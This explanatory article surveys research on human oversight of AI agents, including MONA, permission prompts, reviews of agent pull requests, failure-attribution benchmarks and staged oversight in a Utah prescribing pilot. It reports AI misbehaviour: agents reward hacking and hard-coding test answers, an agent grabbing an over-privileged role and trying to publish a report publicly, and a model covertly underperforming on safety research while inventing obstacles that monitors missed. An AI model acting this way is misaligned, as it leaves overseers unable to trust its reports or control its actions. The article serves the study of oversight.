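| Predicts how much it would help her finish the task herself | Only actions that fit a plan she could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Plans she can follow but could not carry out |
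| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Plans that only the predictor understands |
| Finishes the task herself and uses the result | Also tricks that she can complete without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and uses the result | Also tricks that work in the simulation |
| Uses the real result | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

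They expect the second way to be the best choice in many cases. The third could let an agent learn something like AlphaGo's strange move, if the overseer had a strong Go program to consult, but she would have to trust the predictor. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning why. The overseer would approve the trick without knowing it. Letting the agent explain its own action has a similar drawback, since the agent may learn to explain bad actions persuasively.

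Byrnes doubts that help of this kind will be enough for very advanced work. A capable agent may consider billions of plans, far more than people could judge, so developers would need a model trained to imitate a human overseer. But that model can't rate an idea that no human has a concept for, and an agent inventing new nanotechnology might consider such ideas. Developers would also need to know what happens when the model's ratings differ from a real person's, which Heath's experiment was too small to show.

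In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the agents of the time, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct it. Reward hacking has since become more common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often cheat, sometimes after reasoning explicitly about how to fool the grader. But MONA alone would not stop one of the report's main examples, writing fixed answers to automated tests, because an agent can do that in a single step.

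## Overseeing agents step by step in practice

A person who gives an AI agent a task can judge its work at several points. The agent may present a plan before it starts. While it works, it may show *permission prompts*, where the user allows or refuses a single action, such as running a command or opening a file. A coding agent often submits its finished work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that people can review before adding it to the main program. The log records what the agent did.

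*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 56% inspected the changed lines of code but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. The wording of the question matters, because in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 67% of 115 respondents said they look at the agent's logs or written reasoning. Someone who checks only the code can miss damage the agent did while producing it, such as sending a file of passwords to an outside website.

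### Permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. These high rates don't necessarily mean that users are careless, because a perfect judge would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

To measure how often users catch a dangerous action, Anthropic had a research company give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In "auto mode", where a model rather than the user checks each action, the model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

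The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. They refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring both the model and the tester to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the model. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

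People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action separately blocked about 60% of the seven.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133.

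The difference between 60% and 13.6% may come partly from how often something was wrong. Yan's participants saw a bad action more than one time in three, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real users are probably in a situation closer to that of the testers. Yan's prompts were also about everyday matters, which are easier to understand than computer commands.

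### How experience changes approval

In Salerno's survey, 47.7% of the people who answered questions about permission prompts said they read them carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues note that the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped paying attention.

Experienced users also turn the prompts off more often. A summary on jc-aiwiki of an Anthropic study reports that the use of automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They may therefore be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can work well when the agent takes a mistaken approach that they can correct later,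 but not when it has already sent an email.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

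Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some kind of action, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

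### Reviewing agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Only AI agents had reviewed another 22.7%, and at least one person had taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. So 84% had no recorded human review. (The paper's text also gives 40.34% as the share of reviewed changes with both human and AI reviewers, but the counts in its table give 31.09%.)

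In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person had taken part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones, so these numbers are not evidence that people neglect agents' work in particular. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human changes.

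Someone may have reviewed a change even if no review was recorded. A maintainer may read and approve it without commenting, and the person who assigned the task may have checked the code before the agent submitted it. The figures also combine changes that projects accepted with those they rejected or ignored. A recorded comment also does not prove that someone read the code. Duma and colleagues counted a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review because they could not reliably separate such remarks from real criticism.

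Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent changes in the same collection of projects during 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in these projects went down during the year, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

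Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments points to declining attention. But the agents received updates during the period, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. They had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out this other explanation. To test whether attention declined, the same reviewers could judge a fixed set of changes with known bugs early and late in the year.

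Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about code from agents than about code from other people. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny, more faults in the code or more trouble getting the agent to understand. The study includes only changes that received comments, so its results don't cover changes that people approved without comment.

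Reviewers themselves report being stricter with AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI-written changes:

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
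| Reasoning through the critical cases is usually enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change until an uncertainty is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

This seems hard to reconcile with the rising approval rates. The survey respondents may not be typical of the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, and reviewers may not do what they say. They may also hold AI to a higher standard in principle but lack the time to apply it, since reasoning through every critical case takes far longer than checking that the tests pass.

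### Finding the step that went wrong

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can find where a team of agents went wrong. Each case is the log of a failed task on which several agents worked together, with labels for the agent responsible and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the teams in one part of the benchmark, and people designed the teams in the other.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the original accuracies, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer ones.

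| | Teams assembled by an algorithm | Teams designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step, original paper (2025) | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Exact step, best result by August 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Agent responsible, same 2026 method | 71.2% | 63.8% |

Near misses are common. In the first part, the newer method came within three steps of the right one 84% of the time. Finding the responsible agent is also much easier than finding the step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases with human-designed teams but the right step in only 6.9%.

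Accuracy also depends on the kind of run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used a newer version of the benchmark, Who&When Pro, but left out single-agent runs because models already find the failing step in nearly all of them.

Scores can make models look better than they are if the labelled step tends to come at a similar point in each log, because a program could then do quite well by always guessing that position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports how much a method improves on such a guess.

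Some failures also have no single decisive step. Suppose one agent copies the wrong price at step 4, a second fails to check it at step 9, and a third places the order at step 12. Bakish and colleagues look for the step where the work first went wrong, which is step 4, while *CoEvo-RSI* looks for the step after which nobody could save the task, which is step 12 if the order can't be cancelled.

These tests are easier than live oversight in one important way, because the model is given the full log of a task known to have failed. Someone approving step 4 as it happens can't see the later steps or the outcome, so they have to predict the consequences, much as an overseer in MONA does.

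### Tasks longer than anyone can watch

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the longest tasks public models can complete half the time take a skilled person 27 hours. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Suppose an agent takes one action for every minute the work would take a person. A 27-hour task then has 1,620 actions. At ten seconds each, reading them all takes four and a half hours, and few people would still be paying attention at the end. If the doubling continued for another year, the task would be about ten times as long, and reading the actions would take about 45 hours. The overseer would also need a higher catch rate to keep the same chance of success.

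Developers already report trouble supervising agents. In Wu's survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Half of the respondents both said that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed could not tell what an agent's helpers were doing when several worked at once.

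### How much to judge at a time

Judging larger pieces of work saves time and can also reveal what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full control over the account. The same command would have been right if the user had asked for an administrator, so a reviewer would need to know the request to judge it.

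Most of the problems that make developers step in are of this kind. In Wu's survey, 65% of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a bad or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A prompt that shows a single command is best suited to catching this last problem.

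A plan shows the purpose in a few lines. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more decisions to disagree with and is easy to change before the work begins. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website.

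A finished pull request shows what the agent produced, but people catch a smaller share of the bugs in large changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that even a correct change can be hard to review if nobody has explained the reasons for it, tested it properly or taken responsibility for maintaining it.

Stopping for confirmation at a few points during the task is a compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred this to confirming everything at the end, though that doesn't show they caught more errors. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when their instructions were ambiguous. A good checkpoint comes before an action that can't be undone, while the person can still see how that action fits the original request.

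Grouping steps can help a judge without hiding any of them. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent in logs from the first part of Who&When, leaving the text of the steps unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 then found the exact failing step 48.4% of the time, up from 20.6%. The newer Claude Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%, perhaps because it could already infer the grouping. Nobody has shown that people would benefit as much.

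### Acceptable steps and poor work

Even someone who reads a whole piece of work may not notice that the agent could have done better. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

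OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. Researchers often give up on an approach or run into an obstacle, so a judge who sees one such step has little reason to object. To catch the problem, the judge would have to know that the abandoned solution worked or that the obstacle wasn't real.

Comparing the matched tasks revealed the gap. A reviewer could not have seen it in a single failed task, because the model failed most items in both versions. With success rates of 10% and 16%, a researcher would need about 490 graded items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, assuming the items are independent.

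OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. It thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The overseer would then at least have known that the model was not putting its full effort into the work.

Reading the model's reasoning might expose such behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

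### Loosening oversight in stages

A medical pilot in Utah has a schedule for reducing human approval. Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to new patients, choosing from a short list of products applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages:

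1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The number of patients alone can't justify moving to the next stage. Suppose the physician finds no bad prescriptions among the first 100. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 500 without a bad one, the limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only half, the limits roughly double.

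To justify the second stage, the people running the pilot would therefore need to know how often the physician changed or refused a prescription, how serious the errors were, and how many the physician missed. They could measure the misses by planting some faulty prescriptions, or by having a second physician choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. Since a bad prescription can reach the patient in the second stage, they would also need evidence that a physician can usually correct it before it does much harm. This is more likely for a skin cream than for many other drugs.

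In the third stage, nobody reviews most of the prescriptions. To justify that, the pilot would need follow-up data on whether patients improved or had side effects, including patients whose prescriptions looked fine to the physician. It would also need enough cases from unusual groups, such as people whose rash turned out not to be acne, because the error rate in those groups could be high even if the average is low.

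The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. Suppose an update to the system makes 2% of its prescriptions bad. If a physician checks 20 at random each week, the first week's sample has only a 33% chance of including a bad one. The chance is 80% over four weeks, or 87% in a single week if the physician checks 100. An update would also be a good reason to return to an earlier stage, because the old record comes from a different system.

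Developers could use similar stages for agents that write code or operate computers, but a good record would be weaker evidence of how the agent will perform next. The prescriptions all treat the same condition with a few products, so the first 500 are a reasonable guide to the next. An agent that has run 500 harmless commands may next run a new kind of command. The developer would need a separate record for each kind of action, and for actions that are both rare and hard to undo, there may never be enough cases to justify letting the agent act without approval.
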